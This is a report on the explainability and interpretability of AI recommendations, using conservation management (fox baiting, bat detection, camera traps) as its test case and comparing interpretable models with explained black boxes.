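# Explainability and interpretability in high-stakes AI recommendations, with conservation management as a test case

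## Why a model gave its advice and how the model works

Explainability and interpretability are properties of AI systems that concern whether people can understand what a system produces. Interest in them grew as hospitals, lenders and courts began to rely on models that nobody could readily follow. Conservation agencies now have the same problem when they use AI to find animals in photographs and sound recordings, map where species live and, less often, choose how to spend a limited budget. The system's recommendation is an action, a ranking or an alert given to a person who remains responsible for the decision.

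A hypothetical reserve holds one of the last populations of a small marsupial. Each autumn, its manager can afford either poison baiting for foxes or a new survey of the marsupials. A decision-support system recommends one or the other based on the last marsupial count, the number of foxes recorded by the reserve's cameras, and the time since the last fire. This year it recommends baiting.

The manager can ask why the system made its recommendation. A useful answer might be that the cameras recorded twice as many foxes as last year, and that the system would have recommended the survey if the number had stayed the same. The manager can also ask how the system turns any three numbers into a recommendation. That answer has to describe what the model computes, in what order, and where it switches from one action to the other.

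A good explanation of why a model gave its advice can leave open how the model works, and vice versa. A manager who knows that fox numbers decided this autumn's recommendation still can't tell what the system will recommend after a fire. Nor can the manager tell why the system recommended baiting this time just from knowing that it simulates a thousand futures under each action and picks the action with the better average outcome. The procedure also explains the recommendation only when the model is very small, say three yes-or-no questions on a page, so that the manager can trace this year's numbers through it by hand.

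Explainability here means the ability to give reasons for a model's particular output. Interpretability means a person's ability to follow how a model turns inputs into outputs. Many people use the words differently, and some swap the two meanings.

### Conflicting definitions

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the machine-learning literature and concluded that interpretability had no agreed meaning, although researchers routinely claimed it for their models. Lipton divided it into transparency, which concerns the question "how does the model work?", and post hoc interpretation, which concerns "what else can the model tell me?" and may not explain the mechanism. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) uses the same division.

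Lipton distinguishes three forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it settles on a single solution. A model can have one form without another. For example, a linear model with thousands of inputs has a well-understood training procedure, but nobody could work through its calculations in reasonable time. Lipton therefore refuses to call linear models, rule lists or decision trees interpretable as a class, since a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The definition of interpretability adopted above is closest to simulatability. Both are awkward to apply because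 whether someone can follow a model depends on its size and on the person.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reserves "interpretable" for models constrained in form so that people can use them directly or so that they are consistent with expert knowledge of the domain. For example, a model might be constrained so that predicted risk rises whenever a certain input rises. Rudin doubts that any single definition can serve every domain, and describes a spectrum from fully readable models to lightly constrained ones. Rudin uses "explanation" for a second model that reproduces most of the first model's behaviour, and argues against relying on a black-box model paired with such an explanation when stakes are high. Ecologists who work with images make a similar distinction. Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for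 Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, use "explainability" for methods that help show why a trained model produced an output, and "interpretability" for models whose structure is designed to be understandable.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on philosophy and psychology and treats "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. Both mean the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Explaining a decision is one way to improve that understanding, and designing decisions that are easier to understand is another. Miller also distinguishes justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. The difference is easy to miss in a management report. For example, "Foxes eat the marsupials and baiting kills foxes" is a decent justification for baiting, even if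 the system recommended baiting because of a typing error in the fire records.

The clearest conflict in terminology is with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI Risk Management Framework many organisations consult. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from that framework, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output given what it was designed to do. It then links explainability to "how" a decision came about and interpretability to "why". This is nearly the reverse of the usage in Rudin, in Bent and colleagues, and in this report. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

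International standards bodies have tried to avoid the dispute over terminology. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability as an umbrella term for any property of a system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. A draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 includes a narrower term, intrinsic interpretability, for a model that holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A note adds that access alone is not enough, because millions of parameters are usually unintelligible even when they are open to inspection.

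The same draft defines an explanation as the expression of either a rationale, which is a reason that actually affected the decision, or a justification, which is a reason sufficient to choose that decision whether or not it played any part. A supplier could therefore give a buyer the sentence about foxes eating marsupials and call it an explanation, even if that reason did not affect the model's advice.

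| Source | Term for the reasons behind an output | Term for how the model works |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Post hoc interpretability | Transparency |
| Rudin | Explanation, from a second model | Interpretability |
| Miller | Explanation | No separate term; interpretability and explainability are synonyms |
| NIST | Interpretability | Explainability |
| ISO/IEC | Explainability | Explainability, as an umbrella term |
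| Bent and colleagues | Explainability | Interpretability |

If an agency's contract says "the system must be explainable", a supplier who follows NIST could comply by describing the mechanism, while one who follows Bent and colleagues could provide heatmaps. A safer contract would state the question the agency wants answered and require the answer to identify what affected the output.

### Scope, timing and subject of an explanation

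A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as this autumn's advice to bait, while a global explanation describes how the model arrives at its outputs in general. Bent and colleagues cite research suggesting that what matters globally may not matter at a particular site, though people often assume it does. Ryo and colleagues (2021) showed that black-box models of species distributions may rely on different predictors in different places. Fernandes and colleagues (2020) found that climate was important for predicting the number of plant species, but that nearness to roads and cropland often had more influence for certain plant families. A manager who receives only the global ranking of predictors could spend money on the wrong pressure.

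Local explanations mislead in a different way, because one reassuring example is weak evidence about the model's other outputs. Bent and colleagues recommend aggregating them, for instance by measuring how often the regions that influenced an image model fall on the animal rather than the background across a whole test set.

Explanations can also be either produced after training or built into the model. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a points score, has workings that a person can read directly. Both approaches can give global or local explanations. With a short tree for the fox problem, the whole tree is a global account and the path that this year's numbers take through it is a local one. With a neural network, a separate method might supply a global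 account, such as a list of the inputs that matter most on average, or a local one, such as a statement about this year's fox count. Lipton sees an advantage in post hoc methods because they let people examine an opaque model without giving up any of its predictive performance. However, a post hoc account can be wrong about the model, and a heatmap that looks biologically sensible may still miss what the model used.

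Models that need post hoc explanation are usually called black boxes. Rudin applies the label to functions that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend and to functions that are proprietary. The ISO/IEC draft similarly distinguishes an "opaque box", which lacks intrinsic interpretability, from a "closed box", from which outsiders can obtain only outputs. An agency can negotiate access to a proprietary model before it signs a contract, but access will not make a network with millions of parameters comprehensible.

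The most consequential distinction is between explaining the model and explaining the world. Supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers, pick up associations that may not be causal. Lipton retells a medical case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" was a correct explanation of the model, but it was dangerous as a statement about pneumonia, because a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that helped these patients survive.

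Conservation records can have the same structure. Suppose that rangers have always baited foxes most heavily where marsupials were already declining. A model that learns from those records may associate baiting with decline and advise against it. An accurate explanation of the model would report this association, and a manager who took it to mean that baiting harms marsupials would stop baiting. This mistake is easy to make because people who ask "why" generally want a cause. Miller's review found that statistical generalisations do not satisfy people as explanations unless a causal account comes with them. The explanation is still useful if it lets someone who knows the reserve's history spot the model's mistake. It can also suggest hypotheses, which ecologists then have to test by other means.

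### Detectors, maps and policies

*Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent account of AI's progress in this field. Its 21 authors include staff of universities, conservation charities and Natural England, the public body that advises the UK government on England's natural environment. They describe a first wave in which ecologists moved from Bayesian networks (models that link uncertain quantities by probabilities) to machine learning and deep learning, mostly to analyse data after the fact. In the second wave, in the 2020s, outputs have moved into operations: alerts about intruders from camera traps, gunshot detection from microphones, behaviour inferred from tags on animals, searches for illegal wildlife trade online, and near-real-time maps of land-use change. Ammar and colleagues call the uptake rapid and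 "largely ungated", driven more by what the technology offers than by the questions ecologists and managers had asked. Because the paper is a policy synthesis rather than a systematic survey, it is good evidence of the kinds of tool in use but doesn't show how many agencies depend on them.

Conservation AI tools fall into three groups for the purpose of explaining their outputs: detectors, predictive maps and policies. *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (2023), a white paper from an October 2022 meeting at Harvard University, separates AI that helps managers understand the world, which includes detectors and predictive maps, from AI that helps them act in it, which includes policies.

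Detectors find or identify animals in images or sound. In the British Bat Survey, which Ammar and colleagues use as their case study, volunteers put out acoustic sensors, and an algorithm called BatDetect2 identifies species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Ecologists then review the uncertain calls, the verified calls go back into training, and the results feed national population trends. Explaining why a detector reported a certain bat means identifying what in the recording triggered the report. This explanation is comparatively easy to check, because an expert can go back to the recording.

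When detectors fail, it is often because they respond to something other than the animal. Bent and colleagues cite Beery and colleagues (2019), who found that camera-trap classifiers lost much of their accuracy in new regions, often because they had picked up on the background. In Bent and colleagues' own case study of harbour seals in aerial images, explanation methods traced false detections to backgrounds and seal-like shapes. Such errors carry over into estimates of abundance, which use the detectors' counts.

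Predictive maps estimate what a place contains or will contain. The standard example is the species distribution model, which predicts where a species occurs from environmental data such as temperature, rainfall and land cover. Explaining why the model made a prediction means identifying which conditions raised or lowered it at that location. Facts about the model are easiest to mistake for facts about the world with maps, because the inputs have ecological names. An explanation that cites rainfall may be a real finding about the species, or it may reflect where people looked for it. Predictions are also harder to check than with a photograph. Someone has to visit the site, possibly many times, since failing to find an animal does not prove its absence.

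Ammar and colleagues warn that when newer maps come from very large pretrained models, the outputs can lose their connection to meaningful features of the satellite data. They want explanations that tie predictions to known quantities, for instance by relating predicted vegetation condition to established spectral indices.

A policy, in the technical sense, is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state of the system. Researchers often compute one from a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The fox system and systems that allocate ranger patrols use policies of this kind. People who ask why a system recommended an action nearly always have an alternative in mind. Miller's central lesson from the social sciences is that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unspoken, and that a reply that fits one Q can fail for another.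 For example, "Because foxes eat the marsupials" tells a manager why the system recommended bait rather than doing nothing, but not why it recommended bait rather than a fence, since predation is a reason to use either.

Explaining a policy also involves explaining its purpose. Miller uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why": "how come?", which is about the process behind something, and "what for?", which is about its purpose. For a seal detector, explaining an individual output mostly means describing the process. The advice to bait depends on predictions about what foxes and marsupials will do over the coming years, but also on an objective that someone wrote down, such as the number of marsupials alive in twenty years minus the cost of achieving that number. An explanation that leaves out the objective omits the part that the manager, or the people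 who live next to the reserve, may most want to dispute. Nobody can check the advice against a right answer the way an ecologist can check a bat call, because the manager takes only one of the actions and never sees what the other would have achieved.

Language models fall into more than one of these groups. Ammar and colleagues report that in early trials they were comparable to experts at retrieving conservation evidence under controlled conditions, but remained unreliable when used off the shelf. The trials date from 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. A language model will also write out reasons for its advice on request, and users can easily forget that these reasons are also model output and need checking.

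### Why the stakes are high

The stakes of an ecological model depend on how its output is used, so Bent and colleagues' description of ecology as a whole as a "high-stakes, high-uncertainty domain" seems too broad. A model that discards empty camera-trap frames can make many mistakes before anyone is harmed. Detections in the British Bat Survey inform national indicators and are not used in enforcement. The same detector would need much closer scrutiny if its output could stop a building project.

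When an AI system's output steers conservation management, mistakes are unusually harmful for several reasons, most obviously because extinction cannot be undone. The Harvard workshop paper puts the number of species threatened with extinction by human activities at one million, and many of the decisions that affect them are small and local. An agency loses some money if a system wrongly advises it to keep surveying for a species that has gone, but if the system wrongly advises it to stop, the last population may lose its protection, and nobody will notice because the surveys have ended.

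Conservation also has few of the labelled examples that supervised models need for training and testing. The workshop participants note that labelled satellite and aerial images come mostly from North America and Europe. A model that performs well on these images may not perform as well in the Global South, so its published accuracy can be least informative where managers have the least other information.

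Slow feedback matters most for the argument about explanation. Lipton objects that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then a model's accuracy can justify it, and interpretability serves no purpose. That is a fair point for a system whose results come back within days. But a marsupial population may take years to respond to baiting, and rain and fire affect it in the meantime. By the time the record is long enough to judge the system, the decisions it was meant to improve have already been made. The reasons behind a recommendation are among the few things a manager can examine before deciding. Only experiments with people can establish whether managers who examine those reasons will catch bad advice.

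Finally, the harms often fall on people who had no say in choosing the model. The workshop paper gives the example of lion conservation near settlements, which can raise the risk of conflict between lions and residents. Ammar and colleagues add that Indigenous peoples and local communities often supply the biodiversity data for AI training but keep little control over it, and that camera traps record passers-by as well as wildlife. A herder who loses cattle to a recovering lion population asks a different "why" question from the manager and has a stronger reason to want an answer that can be challenged. Lipton sets demanding conditions for such an answer. It must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and there must be a way to change the decision if those claims are false.

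## Finding out what managers, communities and regulators need to know

An agency that commissions a system has to find out who will need explanations, and for which decisions, before it chooses a model. A manager and a herder need different answers.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, sort people by their relation to the system, in a scheme written with medical software and self-driving cars in mind. Expert users, such as doctors, work with the system's output and may have to answer for the consequences. Prediction-recipients, such as patients, live with the consequences without using the system. In conservation, the manager is an expert user and the herder is a prediction-recipient. A ranger who follows an alert towards armed poachers both uses the system and bears the risk if it is wrong.

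McDermid and colleagues also list six purposes an explanation may serve: clarity, compliance with rules, confidence in a prediction, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. The purpose largely determines what kind of explanation to provide and when. A manager deciding whether to trust this autumn's advice needs a local explanation before spending the money. A herder contesting a decision needs one after the decision is made, and may have a legal right to it. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs a global explanation before anyone uses it.

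The table below applies this approach to conservation.

| Audience | Decision | Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field manager | Bait foxes or survey marsupials this autumn | Why baiting rather than the survey? | The inputs that decided the advice, and the change that would have reversed it |
| Ranger | Respond to a camera alert tonight | What did the camera record, and how often are these alerts wrong? | The image, with the error rate for similar sites |
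| Indigenous or local landholder | Allow monitoring, or contest a restriction | What do you record, who controls it, and how can I correct a mistake? | A plain account of the data and the objective, a named person who is responsible, and a way to challenge the result |
| Agency head | Adopt the system and defend its advice in public | What does it optimise, and where does it fail? | The objective, the weight on each part of it, and test results by region and species |
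| Regulator | Approve, restrict or investigate the system | Does it meet the rules, and can we reconstruct a past decision? | Version records, documentation and tests that an outsider can repeat |
| Model developer | Decide what to fix | Which inputs lead to errors? | Explanations of individual failures, and patterns across a test set |

McDermid and colleagues drew their categories from their own work with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to confirm them. The entries above are also guesses that need checking in interviews with the people concerned.

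Explanation methods can't answer some of these questions. McDermid and colleagues point out that a method can show which inputs a model weights heavily, but the reasons for those weights come from choices people made during development. Suppose the fox model relies on camera counts mainly because its developers had ten years of camera data and only two years of marsupial surveys. A landholder who thinks that is unreasonable needs to talk to the people who made that choice.

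### Why agencies use or ignore decision tools

There is little direct evidence on what makes conservation agencies use a decision tool, and what exists predates the current wave of AI. For *Factors influencing the use of decision support tools*, Gibson, Rogers and colleagues interviewed ten senior policy advisors in September and October 2013 about seven conservation policies in Australia and New Zealand. They chose policies for which a suitable tool already existed. One researcher spoke to one to three advisors per policy, for about 45 minutes each, about how far the agency had used the tool and why. The team then rated how important the advisors considered each of eight factors taken from the literature and the team's own discussions.

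The advisors reported high use of the tool for two policies, moderate use for two, low use for one and none for the other two. The match between the tool's capabilities and the policy's objectives was important for six of the seven policies, more than any other factor. The tool's ability to handle missing information was important for five. The time needed to apply the tool mattered at all for only two. Having a champion for the tool inside the agency, which earlier writers had recommended, also mattered less than expected.

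The most informative comparison involves Marxan, software that looks for the cheapest set of areas that meets a conservation target. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority used it heavily to rezone the reef. Australia's environment department made little use of it for marine reserves in the south-west, and none for buying land for the National Reserve System. The software was equally complex in all three cases, so its complexity can't be the main reason for the difference.

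In the south-west, an advisor said that Marxan could not adequately capture the sustainable use of natural resources, which was one of the policy's aims. Gibson and colleagues reply that its developers had designed it for that kind of trade-off. Marxan did not fit the land-buying programme, however, because it assumes that all the land under consideration is available, and landholders in the programme had to approach the government. The advisor also thought a short list of questions would be enough: "there is no advantage to asking 120 questions when you just need these five."

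The department rejected a different tool, the Project Prioritisation Protocol, because its explicit ranking would have shown the public that the government was choosing between species. The protocol ranks threatened-species projects so that a limited budget achieves more. Australia did not have enough money to carry out all its recovery plans, so it had to prioritise, but the official legal position was that all species must be protected. A clearer explanation would have made the tool less welcome, which is more troubling for anyone who hopes that transparency will win agencies over.

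Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of these reasons are, and Gibson and colleagues did not select the policies to be representative. Two of the seven authors had also co-written publications setting out the tools under study, which could have biased the paper's description of an advisor's objection as a misperception. None of the three tools was a machine-learning model, but the advisors' reasons concern objectives, data and politics, and would apply just as well to a neural network.

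*Practical solutions for making models indispensable in conservation decision-making* (Addison, Rumpff and colleagues, 2013) lists nine objections to using models, found in a search of two decades of literature on conservation, fisheries, water, weeds, climate and biosecurity. Two concern the role of models. Critics say that experts are good enough without them and that models take too much time and money. Five concern the modelling itself. Critics say that models do not match their own understanding of the problem, leave out social, economic and political factors, and are too complicated or too simple. They also say that there are too few data to build models and that poor data make the predictions inaccurate. The last two objections are that model outputs are hard to understand and that they are too uncertain to act on.

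Addison and colleagues illustrate each objection with two quotations but do not count how often people raise it. They propose five remedies:

- correct misconceptions early, for instance by making clear that the model supports the decision-maker and does not replace them;
- agree on objectives and options before modelling their consequences, in a process called structured decision-making;
- involve decision-makers, stakeholders and experts in building the model;
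- communicate better, with short plain documents and face-to-face meetings;
- build trust through frequent contact and by reporting what came of the decision.

They list participation, better communication and trust-building as remedies for all nine objections, which does little to help an agency choose which remedy to fund. They also concede that modellers may have little influence when a decision is highly political.

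### Objections that an explanation can and cannot meet

A simple way to sort objections is to ask whether someone who understood the model perfectly would still object. If Gibson and colleagues are right about the software, the complaint that Marxan could not handle sustainable use would probably have disappeared. Many complaints about complexity would probably have disappeared too. Addison and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks partly because the diagram that participants draw at the start can remain visible in the finished model, which makes the model look less like a black box.

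Understanding a model can also confirm an objection to it. Addison and colleagues cite a habitat model for the Florida panther whose improbable assumptions led to inaccurate conclusions, which permitted development in areas the panthers needed. Anyone who had understood that model would have had better grounds for rejecting it, so an agency should not judge an explanation by whether it increases acceptance.

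When managers distrust the data, an explanation cannot supply a missing survey, but it can show whether the survey's results could change the recommendation. If the fox system would recommend baiting at every plausible marsupial count, the manager can act without knowing the exact number. Gibson and colleagues found something similar in a fishery in south-eastern Australia, where managers set annual catch limits using rules called the Harvest Strategy Framework. The managers could tell which parts of the framework performed poorly when data were missing and treated those outputs with caution, which helped the framework's uptake.

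Explaining a tool's objective cannot make people agree with it. Gibson and colleagues found that governments sometimes want to spread conservation money fairly evenly across regions without writing this down as an aim. A tool that ranks projects by benefit per dollar will conflict with that wish, however clear the explanation. The agency has to decide whether even spending is a goal and, if it is, either add it to the model or openly adjust the results.

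Explaining an AI system's output helps least when people distrust the institution using it. A heatmap showing why a camera's software reported a leopard, for example, doesn't address an objection to the camera itself. *Building trust with marginalized communities in participatory acoustic monitoring through dynamic consent* (Longdon, Acheampong and colleagues, 2026) connects some communities' mistrust of sound recorders to conservation's colonial history. Its framework uses dynamic consent, which lets people revisit their permission as a project goes on. *AI in Nature Conservation* (allAfrica, 2026), an analysis by five South African conservation specialists, says that people who live off the land may experience mass monitoring as an intrusion and sabotage the equipment.

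The same specialists note that AI can use only information that someone has digitised. An ecologist who talks to residents may learn that they plan to expand their farms, which a mapping model will miss. A good explanation would at least list the model's inputs, so that a resident could point out what is missing. The list is useful only if the agency will act on the correction. UKCEH's *Innovate 4 Nature Project Final Report* (2026) warns more broadly that monitoring technology can worsen existing inequities in whose knowledge counts and who takes part in decisions.

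### Programmes that rely on human checks

The British Bat Survey gives people reasons to trust its results without relying on explanations of individual detections. According to Ammar and colleagues, the survey sets its detection software, BatDetect2, to favour sensitivity, so it misses fewer bats but raises more false alarms. Experts then filter the results, paying particular attention to species that are rare or hard to identify. The Bat Conservation Trust, the charity that processes the recordings, documents its methods and any changes to them in peer-reviewed annual reports, and shares the data through national and international biodiversity platforms. The survey also obtains permission from volunteers and landowners, and filters out some sound frequencies so the recorders capture less human speech.

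These practices let someone who doubts a reported decline find out who checked the identifications and whether the method changed that year, which a marked-up spectrogram would not show. But experts who review mainly uncertain calls can miss a confident mistake about a common species. Ammar and colleagues, one of whom works for the Trust, present the survey as a model of good practice but do not measure whether these practices make anyone trust it more.

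Expert checking also depends on having enough experts. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that fieldwork experience among ecologists is declining, so accurate validation of AI outputs "is not guaranteed". An agency that plans to rely on expert checking should find out who will do it in ten years.

Rangers in northern Australia sought to protect that work. The Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area in West Arnhem runs a camera-trap programme to learn how land management affects animals of cultural and conservation concern. After long consultation about safeguards, the rangers and their research partners introduced MegaDetector, a model that finds animals in images. *Indigenous rangers play key role in critical wildlife monitoring* (Morse, 2026) reports that the model reduced the number of images needing analysis from 925,088 to 172,290, and the processing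 time from six months to two. Average data-processing time fell from 52.6 to 41.8 hours a fortnight. The rangers focused more on identifying species, and also spent time documenting language, running workshops and making newsletters and videos.

The concerns in the published accounts are mostly about authority and work. Morse quotes Suzanna Nabulwad, a senior ranger, on the importance of talking to elders "so we use technology the right way on Country", meaning the community's ancestral land. Cara Penton, an ecologist with the programme, described the goal as "strong data" that people have helped to collect, verify and process. Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026), which carries Charles Darwin University's own announcement, adds that the priority was to protect local voices, knowledge and jobs. Leaving species identification to the rangers addressed several of these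 concerns, none of which would have been resolved by explaining how MegaDetector recognises a tree-rat. An auditor would still want to know how many animals were in the roughly 750,000 images the rangers no longer had to examine, and neither account gives that figure.

### Writing a requirement that can fail

Stating the question in the contract is better than asking for an "explainable" system, but the requirement is testable only if it also names who will use the explanation, which cases will test it, and what result counts as failure. Ammar and colleagues recommend that developers of tools for management or policy set performance thresholds in advance, ideally with the users, based on how much risk each decision can tolerate. They have accuracy in mind, but the practice suits explanations too. The numbers in the two examples below are illustrative.

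The first is for the manager who receives advice on fox baiting:

> With each recommendation, the system must give the fox count closest to the current one that would reverse the advice, or state that no count from 0 to 500 would. After delivery, the agency will choose 50 combinations of marsupial count, fox count and years since fire. For each combination, staff will run the system at every fox count from 0 to 500. The system fails if any of its 50 statements is wrong.

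The test takes 25,050 runs, which staff can do with a short script and no access to the model's code. If the system simulates random futures, the supplier must fix the random numbers so that the advice does not change by chance between runs. Passing the test shows only that the statements are true of the model, so a system with a typing error in its fire records could pass. It does not show that the statements help managers reject bad advice.

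The second is for a planning authority that wants to use bat detections as evidence against a building project:

> Each time the system reports a protected species, it must mark the part of the recording that led to the report. The authority will draw 100 reports at random from sites the supplier did not use in training. Two ecologists, who cannot see the system's answer, will each identify the species from the marked part alone. The system fails if both ecologists agree with it in fewer than 95 cases, or if it still reports the species in more than two cases after staff silence the marked part.

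The ecologists' answers show whether the marked sound is good evidence of the species, and silencing that sound shows whether the model depended on it. With exactly 95 agreements in a sample of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 89 to 98 per cent, so an authority that needs to be sure the true rate is at least 95 per cent must set a higher pass mark. A larger sample would let it set that mark closer to 95 per cent. The test also doesn't count bats that the system missed. To measure how often that happens, the authority would need recordings known to contain bats. A false detection could stop a building project and a missed one could lead to the loss of a roost, so the authority should discuss the limits for both errors with builders and bat specialists before any supplier bids.

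## Choosing between an interpretable model and an explained black box

Once an agency knows what each audience needs, it can ask for an interpretable model, which people can read, or a black box with explanations added afterwards. Rudin argues for the interpretable model whenever the stakes are high. A post hoc explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. Many problems also have an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the best black box. When an agency can get such a model, it has no good reason to accept a black box for decisions where mistakes are serious.

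### Explanations that are wrong somewhere

The claim about explanations applies most directly to a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a black box. If a surrogate agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases, it misdescribes the other 10 per cent. A user who has both outputs can spot those disagreements, but agreement doesn't show that the two models reached the answer in the same way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

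Some explanations are true but describe only part of a model's behavior. For example, an agency can check the statement "The system would have recommended the survey if the cameras had recorded 40 fewer foxes" by running the model at each fox count. Rudin objects that such statements don't help people bring in information from outside the database. A manager who knows that a flood has just destroyed most of the fox dens can't tell from one statement how far to discount the advice. With a readable model, the manager could at least see that flooding isn't an input. This is a disadvantage of an explained black box, though an agency might accept it for a large enough gain in accuracy.

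### Trees, points scores and additive models

A short decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions and ends in a recommendation. A rule list does the same with a sequence of if-then statements. Older programs choose one question at a time and may use 200 conditions where five would do. Newer ones search for the model that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces the error rate on the training data by at least one percentage point.

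Rudin reports that one such program, CORELS, produced three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences. The rules predicted arrests in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long forms are also more prone to typing errors. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake. However, COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if its owner published it, so the comparison is better evidence against keeping models secret than against making them complex.

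A points score is a sum of small whole numbers. In one that Rudin reproduces, a person released from prison gets one point for at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24, and loses a point for being 40 or older. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance offence, scores 2, which corresponds to a 73.1 per cent risk of arrest within three years. A clerk can calculate the score on paper, but finding the best set of points is a hard computing problem.

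A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. For the reserve's marsupials, it might be

log-odds of presence = constant + f₁(rainfall) + f₂(years since fire) + f₃(fox count)

where each f is a curve that the program learns from the data. An ecologist can look at the fire curve and object if it rises where the animals are known to starve. The basic form can't represent foxes doing more harm just after a fire, when there is less cover. An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) can, because it adds surfaces for selected pairs of inputs.

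### How much accuracy a readable model costs

We can expect simple models to do well because of the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the effect undermines Breiman's own view that accurate models had to be complex. A dataset's Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. When outcomes depend partly on chance, no model can predict the chance part, so many models perform similarly. If simple functions can approximate complex ones closely enough, a large Rashomon set will also contain simple models.

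*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which researchers can prove that a simple model exists before they find it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rougher test, which is to train several very different kinds of model and compare their scores. Similar scores suggest a large Rashomon set, which would give a simple model a fair chance of matching them.

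Equally accurate models can differ greatly in which inputs matter and in what they predict for individual cases, as *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out. One model of marsupial habitat might rely on rainfall, and an equally accurate one on distance from roads. An agency that explains only the first could mistake that model's reliance on rainfall for a fact about the animal.

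Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin for data in tables, but the loss in accuracy depends on how small the model has to be. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested six models on 24 real datasets from fields such as credit, marketing and health. The models included two black boxes, LightGBM and XGBoost, which are boosted trees that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They also included RuleFit, which extracts rules from trees, and two versions of Krishnamoorthy's own model, IAIML. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

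| Model | Average AUC | Parts to inspect, on average |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 leaves |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 rules and linear terms |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 140 patterns and features |
| IAIML-A | 0.8980 | 134 patterns, features and pair terms |

The EBM lost almost no performance, and the compact models lost about 0.01. But the EBM had more parts than XGBoost, and even 133 rules are too many to fit on an index card. Krishnamoorthy cautions that the parts aren't equivalent, because an EBM's cells form curves that people can inspect, while boosted trees spread each input's effect across many leaves. On three medical datasets of 155 to 768 patients, the better version of IAIML beat all the other methods by 0.005 to 0.01. That is encouraging for conservation, where records are often scarce, although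 choosing the better of two versions after seeing the results overstates the method's advantage.

A model that is only slightly worse on average can still lose most head-to-head comparisons. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* lists the EBM about 160 Elo points below LightGBM, which corresponds to winning about 28 per cent of the time. Elo ratings don't measure how large the losses are. Codesota also describes XGBoost as no longer at the frontier, so comparisons with it can understate the gap to the best black box.

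Additive models without terms for pairs of inputs tend to lose more accuracy. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a model in which an input's curve can change with conditions. The model closed a median of 37 per cent of the accuracy gap between additive models and XGBoost when predicting quantities, and 31 per cent when predicting categories.

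Adding pairs improves accuracy, but the resulting model may not be interpretable in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces an EBM learns are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what they know. Koike restricted each surface to a simple hill, a two-dimensional bell curve that can be asymmetric. On six benchmarks, the restricted model was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. *No silver bullet* goes further and argues that even models such as decision trees need explaining. Lipton made a similar point about deep trees, so an agency that specifies a type of model in a contract should specify its size as well.

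*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs did best overall, but most of the other methods for predicting categories had no stable ranking. Decision trees from a program that searches for the best small tree were much smaller than ordinary ones and nearly as accurate. The study included no black boxes, so it can help an agency choose among readable models but doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, the agency would lose by choosing one over a black box. Billa and colleagues cite *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off.

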